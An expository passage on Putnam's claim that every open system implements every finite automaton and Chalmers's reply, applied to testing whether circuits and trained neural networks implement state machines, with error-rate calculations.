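All tests of internal states need a map from configurations to states. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such maps are too easy to find. He wanted to show that implementing the right automaton can't be what gives something a mind, because every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument in detail. Applied to a rock and one run of the modulo-three machine, it goes like this:

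1. Outside influences such as radiation keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same complete physical state twice.
2. Divide six minutes into one-minute intervals, and let s₁ to s₆ be the sets of physical states that the rock passes through in each. By step 1, these sets don't overlap.
3. On the string 01101, the machine passes through R0, R1, R0, R2, R0 and R2.
4. Let s₁, s₃ and s₅ stand for R0, let s₂ stand for R1, and let s₄ and s₆ stand for R2.
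5. The rock now passes through the machine's states in the right order. Its physical state and surroundings determine each change, so each state causes the next.
6. The same procedure works for any such object and any automaton, so every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton.

Putnam's example was a machine without inputs that alternates between two states. For machines with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that any system with the right input–output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. If he is right, the transition test adds nothing to a perfect output test. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that checks whether each number is prime but outputs 0 either way. On Putnam's view, a device that always outputs 0 would implement that machine.

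Kolen's observers' paradox is about how an observer's choice of outputs changes a system's apparent complexity. Putnam's claim is much broader, because the map in step 4 uses only the fact that the rock's states differ.

### What Chalmers requires

Chalmers replies that the transitions must hold reliably, including those that didn't occur. If the rock were in a state that stands for R1, however it got there, a 0 would have to take it to a state that stands for R2. The run on 01101 never reads a 0 in R1 or a 1 in R2, so the map gives no reason to expect the right result in either case. Even the transitions that did occur might have gone differently if the rock's surroundings had changed slightly.

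This rules out the rock, but Chalmers shows that a fairly simple system can still meet the requirement for any automaton without inputs. It needs a clock, which supplies the transitions by always passing through the same sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it and so supplies different starting points. Chalmers accepts this result because automata without inputs are trivial, since each state has only one possible successor.

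The problem remains when a system takes inputs, although inputs make it harder. A system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton with the same input–output behaviour, under a map that sends each recorded string to the state the automaton would reach after reading it. A transformer's context is also a record of its inputs, so the map that computes the count itself is a modern version of this construction.

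Chalmers therefore also requires states to have independent parts. In his combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of values, and each value belongs to a separate physical region. The transition rules must hold for every combination of values. A fake implementation could meet this requirement only if each part recorded the previous contents of all the others. With three parts, the system would triple in size at every step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

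He admits that this still counts such impossibly large systems as implementations. It may also exclude real implementations, because an ordinary computer can move a value around in memory instead of keeping it in one region. The philosopher Shagrir objects that one system can implement several automata at once. His objection matters for a theory of mind, but less for chip analysis, where a modulo-six counter can also count modulo three without contradiction.

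In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion: over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program, where a trace is the sequence of states on one run. Even if this claim mattered for theories of mind, it would not help an analyst predict what a chip will do on an input no one has tried.

### Applying the reply to circuits and clusters

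A netlist easily meets both of Chalmers's requirements. The next-state formulas for the binary modulo-three circuit give a result for all four bit patterns under both inputs, including the pattern 11, which never occurs in a run from reset. The flip-flops are separate parts that an analyst can set independently in simulation. The map depends only on their values, so no one can adjust it to fit a particular run.

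If the state is divided into independent parts, however, the binary and one-hot circuits implement different automata, because one has two parts and the other has three. An analyst who wants their shared transition table needs a less detailed description that covers only the reachable patterns.

For a recurrent network, by contrast, the analyst fits the map to recorded vectors, and a flexible enough map can fit almost anything. In 100 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 101 vectors into any two groups, unless the vectors have a special arrangement, such as three on one line. A linear map could therefore perfectly fit states assigned at random to a sample of that size.

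K-means has less freedom because it groups vectors by distance without using the states. It also assigns a cluster to every possible vector, so unlike the rock's map, it makes predictions about new runs. X relied on this in his transition test when he fitted the map on 60% of his sequences and froze it before counting transitions on new ones.

He later repeated the test with different transition probabilities. The divergence from the true transitions was 0.158 in the easy version, 0.324 in the medium one and 0.466 in the hard one, compared with 0.408 for random states. Success on this test is informative because a frozen map can fail it. But X made success easier by giving k-means the correct number of states.

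Testing on new sequences still doesn't cover hidden vectors that the network never reaches, and a cluster label doesn't divide a state into components. Chalmers's second requirement suggests a stricter experiment. For the parity language, an analyst could look for one direction in the hidden space that encodes the parity of the 0s and another that encodes the parity of the 1s. Changing one parity should not change the other, and all four combinations should lead to the correct later answers.

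### How far an approximate model holds

A trained network rarely follows a table exactly, so a claim about its states needs an error rate and a range of inputs. The effect of errors over time depends on the machine. Suppose a network follows the table's transitions on 99% of steps, errors strike at random, and the analyst uses the table to predict its state from the start of the string. In the modulo-three machine, errors carry forward. If each error is equally likely to lead to either wrong remainder, the chance that the prediction is right after T steps is

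1/3 + (2/3)(0.985)ᵀ

In a turnstile, the last event alone determines the correct state, so earlier errors don't matter:

| Steps | Modulo-three prediction correct | Turnstile prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 20 | 83% | 99% |
| 100 | 48% | 99% |
| 500 | 33% | 99% |

The same one-step accuracy therefore supports a claim about strings of any length for the turnstile, but only about short strings for the counter. Test length matters in Manhattan too. The random-walk network's compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues used continuations of one token, but 50% when they used full continuations.

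Errors may also be concentrated in certain inputs. On Beckmann and colleagues' training rides, the taxi typically started nine moves from its goal. In the test that produced the incoherent map, the median distance was 32 moves. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the goal made up 0.1% of ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the test. Even if a model failed completely in such states, an average over ordinary rides would barely change.

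The metrics also differ in which errors they detect. The share of legal next moves doesn't reveal whether the model confuses intersections that have the same exits, while the compression score counts one improbable token in 30 continuations as a total failure. For the random-walk network, one can reasonably claim that the position at layer 18 is correct 99.7% of the time on rides like those in training, and that editing it at layer 11 usually redirects the next move when the goal is one move away. Neither result supports a claim about 60-move routes to distant goals.
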